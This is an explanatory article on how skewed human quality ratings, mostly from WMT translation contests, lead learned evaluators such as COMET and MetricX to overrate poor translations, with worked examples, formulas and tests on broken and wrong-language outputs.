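# How skewed human ratings lead learned evaluators to overrate poor outputs

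## What does a learned evaluator learn from, and why are most of its examples good?

A learned evaluator is a model that scores another system's output, such as a machine translation. It is trained on scores that people gave to earlier outputs. Because human rating is slow and expensive, developers use learned evaluators to rank translation systems, pick the best of several candidate translations, and tune new systems to score higher. If an evaluator consistently errs in one direction, the error affects all three uses.

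One such error is that these models tend to score poor work higher than people would, because most of the human ratings they are trained on are of good work. Most of the evidence here comes from machine translation, where the problem is best documented.

### Inside COMET

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) built COMET, a widely used evaluator of translations, from two parts. The larger part is an encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, a neural network that had already learned a good deal about many languages by filling in missing words in ordinary text. The other part is a regression head, a small network that takes the encoder's output and produces a single number.

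The encoder takes in three texts: the source, the machine's translation (the "hypothesis") and a reference translation by a human. It turns every word into a vector, a long list of numbers. COMET blends the vectors from the encoder's different layers and averages them over the words, which leaves one vector per text: *s* for the source, *h* for the hypothesis and *r* for the reference. It then joins six vectors end to end:

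$$x = [h;\ r;\ h \odot s;\ h \odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|]$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The products and differences show how the translation compares with the source and with the reference. The head maps *x* to a predicted score, ŷ.

Training adjusts the network to make the mean squared error as small as possible over N rated examples, where *y* is the human score:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

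Rei and colleagues kept the encoder fixed for the first pass through the data and trained only the head, which starts from random weights. They then trained both together. The encoder already has some knowledge of language, but the model has to learn from the rated examples what deserves a 90 and what deserves a 30. The mix of ratings affects the predictions because training minimizes the average error over those examples. If half of them are near-perfect translations, those translations make up half of the terms in the average.

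COMET also has a version that needs no reference. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers make it by leaving the reference out of the input. Scoring a translation against only its source is called quality estimation (QE), and COMET's QE models are called CometKiwi. Outside a test set, a human translation is seldom available, so QE is often the only option. It is also harder, because the model has no correct translation to compare against.

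### The human scores and which way they run

Researchers train evaluators on several kinds of human score, and not all of them run in the same direction.

| Scale | What the human does | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment (DA) | Gives the whole segment one number | 100 | 0 |
| Error span annotation (ESA) | Marks minor and major errors, then gives the segment one number | 100 | 0 |
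| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks errors by severity and category; a formula adds up penalties | 0 | No fixed limit (25 in older data) |
| Human-mediated translation edit rate (HTER) | Corrects the translation; a program computes the share that changed | 0 | 1 |

A segment is a sentence or, in recent years, often a paragraph. DA is the cheapest of these scales, and Zouhar, Chen and colleagues say it is still the most abundant source of training data. Most DA raters are not experts, whereas MQM needs professional translators.

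MQM scores can be confusing because papers give them different signs. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) count −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one, so a higher score is better. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) use the same weights as positive penalties, so a lower score is better. Rei and colleagues used a variant that starts at 100 and subtracts a penalty that depends on sentence length. In all three versions, an error-free translation gets the best possible score.

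Raters also differ in how strict they are. One gives a decent translation 90 and another gives it 70. The usual remedy is to z-normalise the scores rater by rater:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *x* is the raw score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores that rater gave. For a rater with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 15, a raw score of 95 becomes +1, a 50 becomes −2 and a 20 becomes −4.

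The formula shifts and rescales a rater's scores without changing the shape of their distribution, so skewed ratings stay just as skewed. It also sets every rater's average to zero, so if one rater scored only weak translations and another scored only strong ones, both sets average zero despite the difference in quality.

For the first stage of training MetricX-25, Google's evaluator, Juraska and colleagues combine the z-scores for each segment, flip the sign and clip the result to the range from −1 to 1. If the rater above were the only one, the translations worth 50 and 20 would get the same training target. Clipping had performed best in earlier work, and a second stage of training returns to raw DA scores. But when most ratings are high, the long tail of the distribution is on the poor side, so clipping removes more of the differences between poor translations than between good ones.

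A model's raw output may not be on any scale that human raters used. MetricX-25 needs a final conversion to produce ESA and MQM scores. Common versions of COMET give scores between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that people would give the translation 80 out of 100. Showing that an evaluator overrates an output therefore requires first putting the evaluator's score and the human score on the same scale.

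### How lopsided the ratings are

The largest public collection of ratings comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly contest between translation systems and has people score the entries. Agrawal and colleagues counted the translations with no errors in WMT's MQM data. In the 2022 data, the share was 51.5% for English–German, 42.7% for English–Russian and 46.4% for Chinese–English, with roughly 18,000 to 26,000 rated translations for each pair. In a separate set of customer chats from the same year, it was above 60%. Roughly half the examples an evaluator learns from in such data therefore have the highest possible score.

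The 2023 data look more mixed, with perfect translations making up 50.8% of the Hebrew–English set, 25.4% of English–German and 19.1% of Chinese–English. The English–German figure is low partly because raters judged whole paragraphs that year, and a longer text has more chances to contain a mistake. If 80% of sentences were clean and errors occurred independently, only about a third of five-sentence paragraphs would be clean. But paragraph length does not explain the Chinese–English drop, so the share of perfect translations evidently varies a good deal with the year's texts, systems and raters. Still, more than half of the translations in every set had no major error.

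DA scores are skewed the same way, though less uniformly. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues averaged all the WMT scores up to 2023 for each of 37 translation directions and put them on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages run from 0.51, just above the midpoint, for German–Czech to 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali, and 22 are above 0.7. English–German, one of the most studied directions, averages 0.84. These averages don't show how the scores are distributed, and a direction at 0.51 may well have plenty of poor examples. Poor examples are scarcest in the directions where translation works best. Sun and colleagues found in 2020 that HTER data are also skewed toward good quality.

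### Why so few poor outputs get a rating

The skew is an unintended result of collecting ratings to judge a contest, since people enter the best system they have. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between translation directions to how much training data a language has, how similar the two languages are and how much interest the pair attracts. For a well-resourced pair, all of these push the entries toward the top of the scale.

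Organisers then drop weaker entries before people rate them, because rating is slow. In 2025 the contest had 36 entries from participants and 24 sets of translations that the organisers collected from large language models and online services. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report 7,182 ratings for English–Japanese alone, at about 89 seconds per segment, or some 178 hours of work. The organisers aimed for human ratings of about 18 systems per language pair. They used an automatic ranking to choose the eight best systems from the restricted track of the contest, then filled the remaining places with the best of the other systems.

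For most pairs, that ranking was an average of several automatic evaluators, including CometKiwi and a MetricX model. Learned evaluators therefore help determine which outputs people rate, and those ratings are used to train the next evaluators. A system that current evaluators score low may never get a human rating, whereas human raters may still catch a bad system that the evaluators overrate.

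WMT changed its approach for 2026 and announced that people would rate every system, with a possible exception for obviously bad outliers. But the plan also included dynamic sampling, which "gradually samples weaker systems less and less". This is a sensible way to spend a budget when the aim is to find the best system, but it means that the weakest systems contribute the fewest examples for training an evaluator.

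Meanwhile, translation systems keep improving. Agrawal and colleagues cite WMT results in which current systems often score between 80 and 90 on the DA scale. In *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Cohere describe a model that translated more than 90% of their training documents without a major error after only the first of five training steps. They had to look for difficult text to keep improving it.

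Some kinds of failure are too rare in the standard WMT ratings for MetricX to learn that they are bad. Juraska and colleagues therefore add a small amount of artificial data to its training, including fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the source and translations that leave part of it out.

### Harder tests since 2025

By 2024 the high scores had become a problem for the contest itself, because nearly every entrant did well and the scores could not distinguish between them. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) plots that year's human scores. The best system for each language almost always got between 90 and 100 ESA points, and the top English–Spanish systems made barely any errors.

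The organisers of the 2025 contest responded with harder texts. For news, social media and speech, they used a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, and kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality. They then gave raters only the half of the resulting test set on which the systems' translations differed most. The top scores fell. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues found that most segments still had at least one translation scoring 90 or more, but even the leading system often scored below 90. In thirteen of the fourteen language pairs with ESA scores, the leading system averaged between 82.0 and 94.5. In the other pair, English–Maasai, it averaged 11.5.

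A drop from 95 to 85 does not make a translation poor, though. In *Contrastive ESA*, by Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), professional translators rescored part of the 2025 English–Japanese data using a scale with a written description for each range of scores. On this scale, 85 to 100 is "very good", 65 to 80 is "good", and only 20 or less means that the text needs retranslating. When raters saw three translations at a time, the nine machine systems averaged between 64.5 and 83.2, so even the weakest was close to "good". The 2025 data do contain very low scores, but many are for Maasai translations, which probably don't help an evaluator much in recognising a bad German one.

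The texts seem to have become harder again in 2026. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues had people mark errors in the same system's output on the 2024 and 2026 test sets, in nine languages. The share of segments with at least one major error rose from 15.8% to 24.0%. It rose from 22.9% to 37.1% for German and from 7.6% to 13.9% for French, but barely changed for Italian and fell from 29.9% to 19.3% for Korean. The size of the change is uncertain because the two rounds took place in different months with partly different raters. The 2026 material itself also makes a rise plausible. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) worked with 2026 material in which 2,706 of 3,277 documents came with a video or a screenshot. Raters judged the translations of those documents against the video or image, and the text of the spoken ones was an automatic transcript.

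Holding the system constant isolates the effect of harder texts, but it doesn't account for which systems the raters see and how often. The 2026 plan to sample weak systems less would offset some of that effect by raising the share of good translations. The skew has probably eased since 2024, mostly because fewer translations get near-perfect scores and much less because more are really bad. Even on the harder test, about three-quarters of the segments from this one system, which is strong but not the best available, had no major errors.

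Even this change will be slow to affect evaluators. MetricX-25 was trained on DA scores collected between 2015 and 2023 and MQM scores from 2020 to 2023, all of which predate the harder tests.

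## Why does a shortage of poor examples raise the scores of poor outputs?

An evaluator learns from its training data what good and poor outputs look like and how common each is. When it is unclear how good an output is, as when a translation shows signs of both good and poor quality, its score moves toward the scores that were common in training, which in machine translation are usually high.

### The best single guess is an average

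Suppose a network turns ten translations into nearly the same vector, so it has to give all ten the same score. People gave nine of them 90 and one of them 20. If the network predicts 90, the average squared error is 490. The error is lowest, at 441, when it predicts 83, the average of the ten human scores. That prediction is 63 points too high for the translation that people scored 20.

The same holds for any input *x*. If the model predicts a number *c*, the expected squared error is smallest where its slope is zero:

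$$\frac{d}{dc}\,E[(c-y)^2\mid x] = 2\,(c-E[y\mid x]) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = E[y\mid x]$$

Minimizing squared error, as COMET's training does, therefore pushes the prediction toward E[*y*|*x*], the average human score of the training examples that look like *x*. In the example, the prediction is 7 points too low for each of the nine good translations and 63 points too high for the poor one. These errors sum to zero, but the poor translation accounts for half of the total absolute error.

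Some models minimize absolute error instead, so their best prediction is the median. Here that would be 90, which is even further from 20. In *Limitations of MT Quality Estimation Supervised Systems*, an early account of this problem, Moreau and Vogel (2014) found that the systems of the time rarely gave very high or very low scores. They argued that, without clear evidence, a system does best by predicting the most common answer. Nie, Tang and Hong (2024) show the same problem in medicine in *Dist Loss*. Their standard model, also trained on absolute error, estimated blood potassium from heart recordings. Most of its predictions fell in the normal range, and few reached the dangerous levels that doctors most need to catch.

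### How the training mix gets into the score

The average E[*y*|*x*] gives a weight to every score the output might deserve. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\;p_{\text{train}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Here *p*(*x*|*y*) is how often outputs of quality *y* look like *x*, and *p*<sub>train</sub>(*y*) is the label distribution, called the prior. The denominator only makes the weights add up to one.

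Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, compared these weights with the ones a model would learn from balanced data, in which every score is equally common. Dividing one version of Bayes' rule by the other cancels *p*(*x*|*y*) and leaves:

$$\frac{p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{bal}}(y\mid x)} \propto \frac{p_{\text{train}}(y)}{p_{\text{bal}}(y)}$$

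The symbol ∝ means the two sides differ only by a factor that is the same for every score. So if the skewed data contain a fifth as many 20s as the balanced data and 1.8 times as many 90s, the weight of a 20 relative to that of a 90 falls by a factor of nine. Ren and colleagues used the identity to design a corrected training loss, Balanced MSE.

The claim that a model trained on squared error will "underestimate on rare labels" refers to the probability of a rare label, not its value. In translation, the rare labels are the low scores, so a model that gives them too little weight predicts scores that are too high.

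The identity assumes that *p*(*x*|*y*) is the same in both sets of data, so outputs of a given quality look the same however common they are. *Prior shift* is a change in *p*(*y*) alone, as defined in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026). The assumption would hold if someone deleted poor examples at random. It is less safe when the low scores in training come mostly from one source, such as the Maasai translations in the 2025 WMT ratings, and the poor outputs in use come from another.

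### A worked example

Suppose outputs are either poor, with a human score of 20, or good, with a score of 90. The only evidence of quality is a warning sign, such as an oddly short translation, which appears in 80% of poor outputs and 20% of good ones.

If half of 1,000 training examples are poor, 400 poor outputs and 100 good ones show the sign. Their average score is 34, so the model predicts 34 for an output with the sign. If only 10% of the examples are poor, 80 poor outputs and 180 good ones show it, and the average is 68. The sign is just as informative as before, but most of the outputs that have it are now good.

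| Share of poor examples in training | Score with the sign | Score without the sign | Average score of poor outputs | Average score of good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 | 76 | 42 | 68 |
| 10% | 68 | 88 | 72 | 84 |
| 2% | 85 | 90 | 86 | 89 |

Some poor outputs lack the sign, so the average score for poor outputs combines the model's scores for outputs with and without it. When half the examples are poor, this average is 42, which is above 20 because the sign is unreliable. When only a tenth are poor, the average rises by 30 points to 72. When 2% are poor, the model hardly separates poor outputs from good ones.

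The model trained on 10% poor examples is nonetheless right on average for outputs with that same mix, since its mean prediction and the mean human score are both 83. It is also calibrated, because the outputs it scores at 68 have an average human score of 68, although no single output deserves that score. The balanced model would do worse on this mix, with a mean prediction of 65 and a mean squared error of 784 instead of 367.

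Medical researchers have found the same trade-off in models that predict rare diseases. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites simulations in which rebalancing the training data made models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome. It also cites a study in which models trained without rebalancing were always calibrated at least as well as the rebalanced ones.

The evaluator's average scores become inaccurate when the mix of good and poor outputs differs from the mix in its training data. Suppose that a new translation system produces poor outputs half the time, so its true average is 55. The evaluator trained on 10% poor examples gives it 78. It gives 83 to a system with 10% poor outputs, which is correct. The evaluator still ranks the two systems correctly, but it shrinks the difference between them from 28 points to 5. Even if the mix never changes, a developer who uses the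 scores to find the worst translations will see most of them rated as decent.

The effect nearly disappears when the evidence is clear. If the sign appeared in 99% of poor outputs and 1% of good ones, the balanced model would score an output with the sign at 21, and the model trained on 10% poor examples would score it at 26. Skewed training should therefore do little harm when a translation is obvious gibberish of a kind the evaluator has often seen, and much more harm when a translation reads well but gets the meaning wrong.

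### From two scores to a full scale

Human scores take many values, and a second model handles them. Let the training scores have mean *m* and standard deviation σ<sub>y</sub>. Treat the evidence in the text as a noisy reading of quality, *e*, which equals the true quality *y* plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ<sub>e</sub>. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average human score for a given reading is:

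$$\hat{y} = m + r\,(e-m), \qquad r=\frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_y^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

The number *r* is the reliability of the evidence. With perfect evidence *r* is 1 and the prediction equals the reading. With worthless evidence *r* is 0 and every output gets the training mean. Readings of outputs with true quality *y* average out at *y*, so their average prediction is *m* + *r*(*y* − *m*). Subtracting *y* gives the average overestimation:

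$$\text{overestimation at } y = (1-r)\,(m-y)$$

Outputs below the training mean score too high, and outputs above it score too low. The error grows with distance from the mean.

Astronomers have the same problem when they estimate the properties of stars from noisy light measurements. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) derives the factor *r* for a fitted straight line. Noise in the input spreads the data points horizontally but not vertically, so the best-fitting line is too flat. Noise in the human scores scatters the points vertically but leaves the expected slope unchanged, so more careful raters would not remove the pull toward the mean.

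Neural networks show this shrinkage too. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), Ting trained a small network on 1,000 examples of a straight-line relation with noisy inputs. The slope of predictions against true values was about 0.5 when the noise was as large as the spread of the true values, and about 0.9 when the spread was three times the noise. Both figures match the formula. Ting spread the training values evenly, so shrinkage doesn't require skewed data, but skew changes the value that predictions shrink toward and usually how much they shrink.

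A shortage of poor examples raises the training mean, *m*, and the evaluator pulls its scores toward that mean. When *m* is in the middle of the scale, as in Moreau and Vogel's post-editing data (average HTER 0.32), very good and very bad outputs are misscored by about the same amount. When *m* is near the top, bad outputs can be much further from it than good ones, so their scores shift more. If *m* is 85 and reliability is 0.5, a perfect translation loses 7.5 points and a translation worth 20 gains 32.5.

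**A narrow spread lowers *r*.** If nearly all scores lie between 80 and 95, a reading of 40 is more likely to come from a misreading than from a translation that deserves 40. In the worked example, as the share of poor examples falls from half to a tenth, the mean rises from 55 to 83 and the standard deviation falls from 35 to 21. The warning sign is no noisier, but *r* drops from 0.36 to 0.17. Putting 0.17 and 83 into the formula gives an overestimate of 52 points for poor outputs, which score 72 instead of the 20 they deserve.

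Translation data show how much the spread of ratings can vary. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes Wikipedia sentences that professional translators rated on the DA scale. It also reports how well a QE model's scores correlated with the translators' scores after the model was trained on 7,000 rated sentences per language pair.

| Language pair | Mean DA score | Middle half of the scores | Correlation with human scores |
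|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 84.8 | 80.7–92.7 | 0.273 |
| English–Chinese | 67.0 | 58.7–79.0 | 0.371 |
| Romanian–English | 68.8 | 50.1–92.3 | 0.763 |
| Sinhala–English | 51.4 | 26.0–77.7 | 0.473 |

The paper attributes the low correlations for English–German and English–Chinese mainly to how little translation quality varies in those pairs. The Chinese and Romanian pairs have similar means but very different spreads and correlations, which supports this explanation. Sinhala fits it less well, because it has the widest spread in the table but only a middling correlation, perhaps because language models are weaker in Sinhala and the evidence is noisier.

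These correlations can be used to estimate the bias roughly. For a calibrated model, *r* equals the squared correlation between its predictions and the human scores, which is 0.07 for English–German and 0.58 for Romanian–English. By the formula, a translation that people scored at 40 would get about 81 from the model in the German data and 52 in the Romanian data. With the German mean but the Romanian *r*, it would get about 59, so the low reliability raises the score more than the high mean does. These estimates assume that the model was calibrated on the 0–100 scale and that its average prediction rises in a straight line with quality. The second assumption is doubtful for the German scores, which are too lopsided to follow a bell curve.

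The theory also predicts that a calibrated model's scores are less spread out than the human scores, and that the ratio of the two standard deviations equals the correlation. Moreau and Vogel's results come fairly close. On their three datasets, the ratios were 0.57, 0.41 and 0.55, and the rank correlations on separate test data were 0.56, 0.44 and 0.70. An exact match was unlikely because their system minimized absolute error.

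Ren and colleagues tested the effect of the label distribution more directly, on artificial data. They drew 1,024 labels from a distribution with most of its values at one end, built a noisy input for each, and fitted a straight line to predict the labels from the inputs. On evenly spread test labels, the mean squared error was 6.0 with mild skew, 13.1 with moderate skew and 18.6 with strong skew. A thousand points are plenty for fitting a straight line, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain the increase.

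### Too few poor examples to learn from

The worked example assumes that the model has learned exactly how often poor and good outputs show the warning sign. A real model has to estimate these rates from its training data, and may do so badly if it has only a handful of poor examples. This problem, scarcity, is easy to confuse with the effect of the prior because both come from a shortage of poor examples. Scarcity depends on the *number* of poor examples, while the effect of the prior depends on their *proportion*. If 10% of a million ratings were for poor outputs, the model would have 100,000 poor examples to learn from, but it would still give an output with the warning sign a score of 68.

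*Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2021) reports an apparent effect of scarcity in a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs, very few of which showed small children. For 30-year-olds, the network's internal features, the numbers from which it computes the age, were more like those for one-year-olds than like those for 17-year-olds. People can easily tell a baby from a 30-year-old, so the photographs contain enough evidence to separate them, but the network had not learned to use it.

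Scarcity also makes the prior effect worse. If the network's features for babies resemble those for adults, most examples with baby-like features are adults, and their average age is far too high. Similarly, an evaluator that has not learned to detect a certain kind of error will group translations containing it with good translations. Scarcity thus makes the evidence noisier, which lowers *r* in the formula.

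Repeating the rare examples until the training data are balanced can separate the two causes, because it changes the proportions without adding information about what poor outputs look like. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) tested this with image classifiers. Repetition improved performance in almost every case, but not to the level of a classifier trained on the original, balanced images. The proportions were evidently part of the problem, and the missing images probably account for much of the rest.

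Moreau and Vogel tried something similar with translations, resampling their training sentences to spread the scores more evenly. On the HTER data, their original model put no test sentences in the worst range, which held the worst 5% of the training sentences. The rebalanced model found 70% of the test sentences that belonged there. The training data had already contained the evidence needed to detect many of them, but its original proportions had kept the scores away from the extreme. However, only 15% of the sentences that the rebalanced model put in this range belonged there, and the average error rose from 0.15 to 0.27.

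Retraining a model from different random starting points also helps distinguish scarcity from the prior effect. The prior effect should be about the same each time because the label distribution hasn't changed, whereas what a network learns from a few examples depends more on luck. In *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026) trained networks on nine sets of sensor data with ten random starts each. For one air pollutant, the average error was 38 in the common range, with a margin of uncertainty of 0.6 across the ten runs, and 292 in the rarest range, with a margin of 37. We would expect larger errors from either cause, but the larger variation points to scarcity.

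### Why rare scores are not always the worst predicted

Yang and colleagues tested whether a shortage of training examples affects numerical predictions, such as scores, in the same way as it affects categories. They gave the same label counts to two datasets, one of images in 100 categories and the other of photographs of people aged 0 to 99. They trained the same type of network on each and tested it on balanced data. The correlation between error and label frequency was −0.76 for the categories, so rarer categories had larger errors. It was only −0.47 for the ages, so the error at each age depended less closely on how many training examples had exactly that age.

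This is because neighbouring ages share information. Photographs of people aged 70 and 72 help a network recognise someone aged 71, even if it has seen nobody that age, whereas pictures of bicycles don't help much with recognising tulips. When Yang and colleagues smoothed the counts so that examples of nearby ages also counted towards each age, the correlation became −0.83. They call this label distribution smoothing and also use it as a remedy.

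The prior effect depends on where a rare score sits relative to the common ones, as well as on how rare it is. If 50s are rare but 40s and 60s are common, predictions for an output that deserves a 50 are pulled both up and down, and the two pulls roughly cancel. If 20s are rare and the dataset is full of 90s, nearly all of the pull is upward. A gap in the middle of the ratings therefore distorts an evaluator's scores much less than a shortage of everything below 50, which is the kind of shortage that translation data tend to have.

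The dataset in Yang and colleagues' study that most resembles translation quality ratings is the text one, in which people rated how similar two sentences were in meaning, from 0 to 5. With a standard model, the mean squared error was 0.85 for common scores, 1.52 for moderately rare ones and 0.98 for the rarest. On one of the age datasets, by contrast, the average error rose from 7 years for common ages to 26 for the rarest. So the number of training examples with a given score poorly predicts how large an evaluator's errors will be at that score.

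### Would more ratings help?

More ratings with the same mix of scores would make poor examples less scarce but would not change the prior. With ten times as many examples, of which 10% are poor, 31% of the outputs with the warning sign would still be poor and their average score would still be 68. Ting's factor *r* does not include the number of examples.

*A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (Denil and Trappenberg, 2011) showed the difference with artificial data. They trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to separate two groups of points, and varied the imbalance, the overlap between the groups and the number of training points, from 25 to 6,400. When the groups did not overlap, imbalance hurt performance with small training sets but hardly mattered with large ones. When the groups overlapped heavily and one was much larger, performance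 dropped sharply, and more data did not improve it. The drop came when about 78% of the points belonged to the larger group, which is less lopsided than the 90–10 split in the worked example.

Denil and Trappenberg attributed the drop to the classifier overfitting to chance patterns in the training data where the two groups overlapped. Bayes' rule predicts some loss even without overfitting, because an example that could belong to either group is more likely to belong to the larger one. More data helped when the evidence was clear, but not when ambiguity and imbalance were both severe.

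In practice the distinction is less strict, because a larger dataset can also help an evaluator find better evidence. It might learn to recognise a mistranslated idiom that it previously missed. That would be like replacing the 80% sign with the 99% one, and the score of a poor output that shows the sign would fall from 68 to 26 with no change in the mix. More data helps in this way only while the evaluator's input still contains evidence it has not learned to use.

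Moreau and Vogel's system was already close to that limit. It described each sentence and its translation with 17 numbers, many of which depended on the source sentence alone. When given translations that a human editor had corrected, it scored them almost the same as the uncorrected versions, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Ten times as many ratings would hardly have helped, because the 17 numbers barely changed when a bad translation was corrected. Modern encoders process the full text and can detect far more differences, so more ratings should help them more. But when a source sentence is ambiguous and no reference or context settles its meaning, even a perfect reader could not be sure whether the translation is right, and the score would still depend partly on how often translations in the training data were good.

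## What does an evaluator do with bad outputs unlike any it was trained on?

Some failures are missing from the ratings. Teams hardly ever enter a contest with a system that returns blank lines, writes in the wrong language or outputs a sentence from some other document, so raters almost never score these failures. If *x* is such an output, no training example looks like it, so there is no average score of similar examples from which to predict the evaluator's score. That score depends on how the evaluator's network extrapolates.

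### Falling back on a constant

One possibility is that the network falls back on an average score. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often do something like this. They compared predictions for unfamiliar inputs with the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

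$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

Here 𝓛 is the penalty for predicting *f* when the label is *y*. For squared error, the solution is the mean of all the training labels.

This is not the shrinkage described earlier, because training gives a network no direct reason to hedge on inputs that it never sees. Kang and colleagues trace the fallback to the way signals pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies the features from the previous layer, φ, by a table of weights, *W*, and adds constants, *b*, called biases:

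$$\phi_{i+1}=\sigma(W_i\,\phi_i+b_i)$$

The symbol σ stands for a simple nonlinear function. In a trained network, the weights respond strongly to only a few combinations of features, mostly those that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces other combinations, so the product *Wφ* is smaller. The signal weakens further in later layers, until the constants account for most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated the network's output with all the features in a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the optimal constant solution. They also proved that in a simplified type of network, unfamiliar inputs can easily lose their signal this way.

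They looked for the pattern in eight datasets. They measured how unfamiliar each set of test inputs was by training a second, small model to distinguish it from the training inputs. The more easily the small model could do this, the closer the main network's predictions generally came to the constant. This held for three loss functions and several network designs. However, seven of the eight datasets consisted of images. The other contained Amazon reviews, and there they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the main network had misclassified, which may have favoured less confident predictions.

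Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered to fool a classifier, produced larger features than ordinary images did, and predictions further from the constant. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its predictions toward the constant, but adding random specks to the photographs raised the predicted ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

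They did not test quality estimation. If evaluators reverted fully to the constant, a blank line would score about as well as an average translation, which in skewed data is a good one. The specks suggest a different risk, that a new kind of failure may happen to have a feature the evaluator associates with high ratings.

### Blank, random and wrong-language output

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues ran tests that help distinguish these possibilities. They replaced a real system's translations from the 2023 WMT contest with broken output. For the fluent but unrelated sentences, they used human translations from the previous year's contest in random order. To make nonsense, they shuffled the words within those sentences. The table gives the range of average scores over four translation directions, between English and German and between English and Chinese.

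| Output | COMET, with a reference | CometKiwi, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Real translations | 0.80–0.86 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Empty | 0.34–0.39 | 0.32–0.54 |
| Fluent but unrelated | 0.33–0.43 | 0.33–0.45 |
| Unrelated, with words shuffled | 0.24–0.42 | 0.23–0.39 |

If the evaluator had fully reverted to the mean human rating, it would have given all the broken outputs roughly the same high score. That mean was between 0.72 and 0.75 in the WMT data for 2019 to 2021, but most of the broken outputs scored around half that, so the evaluator reverted only partly, if at all.

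COMET may not be overrating an empty translation when it gives it 0.34. The DA guidelines would give it 0, but COMET's scale need not match the human one. If COMET also gives about 0.35 to the worst real translations, then it correctly rates an empty translation as a very bad one.

COMET probably does fairly well here because of the form of its input. Its head receives the differences between the vectors for the translation, the source and the reference. In training, larger differences presumably went with lower ratings. An unrelated sentence is unlike the translations COMET was trained on, but it produces a large difference, which is a stronger form of a signal the head has already learned to use.

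The same reasoning predicts that an evaluator will misjudge a bad output whose vector is nearly the same as a good one's. Output in the wrong language can be such a case, because COMET's multilingual encoder probably gives a Russian sentence and its Ukrainian counterpart similar vectors. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues took English sentences that should have been translated into Russian and gave COMET the system's Ukrainian translations instead. The average score fell only from 0.85 to 0.80. When Ukrainian was wanted, Russian output scored 0.81 instead of 0.83. Chinese output scored much lower, about 0.54 in both cases, but still higher than fluent, unrelated sentences in the right language, which scored 0.46 and 0.47.

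In these tests, the most overrated failures were those that most resembled a good translation. Nobody rated the wrong-language outputs, so the exact overestimation is unknown, but someone who asked for Russian would hardly call a Ukrainian translation almost as good. An empty line that scores 0.34, by contrast, is unlikely to mislead anyone.

The scores for empty lines also varied, although a blank translation is equally useless for every source sentence and should always get the same score. CometKiwi's only inputs are the source and the translation, so this variation must come from the source. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has learned how difficult source sentences are and adjusts its scores accordingly. On the German–English test, it scored 8 of 550 real translations below a blank line for the same source.

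### Scoring a translation without reading the source

Source difficulty is an example of a shortcut, a feature that accompanies good ratings in the training data but does not make a translation good. Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020), in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, found some very crude ones. Their English–German data came from software manuals full of sentences like "Click X to go to Y". About 37% of the translations contained a double quotation mark, and 74% of those had an HTER below 0.1, meaning editors had changed hardly anything. A model could do well on this data by giving high scores to translations that contain quotation marks.

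Sun and colleagues then trained some QE models with only the translations as input and others with only the sources. The translation-only version of a model built on BERT, an encoder similar to COMET's, reached at least 90% of the full model's correlation with human scores on five of eight test sets and 77% to 88% on the other three. The source-only version, which never received the text it was scoring, reached 62% to 95%.

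The translation-only result makes some sense, because clumsy wording is a real fault and a system that writes clumsily probably also makes more mistakes of meaning. Fluency is therefore a fair guide to quality as long as the two faults occur together. But a model that relies on fluency will also give a high score to a fluent translation that gets the meaning wrong.

A separately trained half-input model shows that the data contain a shortcut, but a model that sees both texts might not use it. Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, tested this more directly by training a leading QE model on both texts and then removing one of them at test time. They used the Wikipedia ratings described earlier, which Sun and colleagues had helped to collect partly to get rid of such shortcuts. For English–German and English–Chinese, the model still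 depended mostly on the translation. For Romanian–English, its performance dropped sharply when either text was missing.

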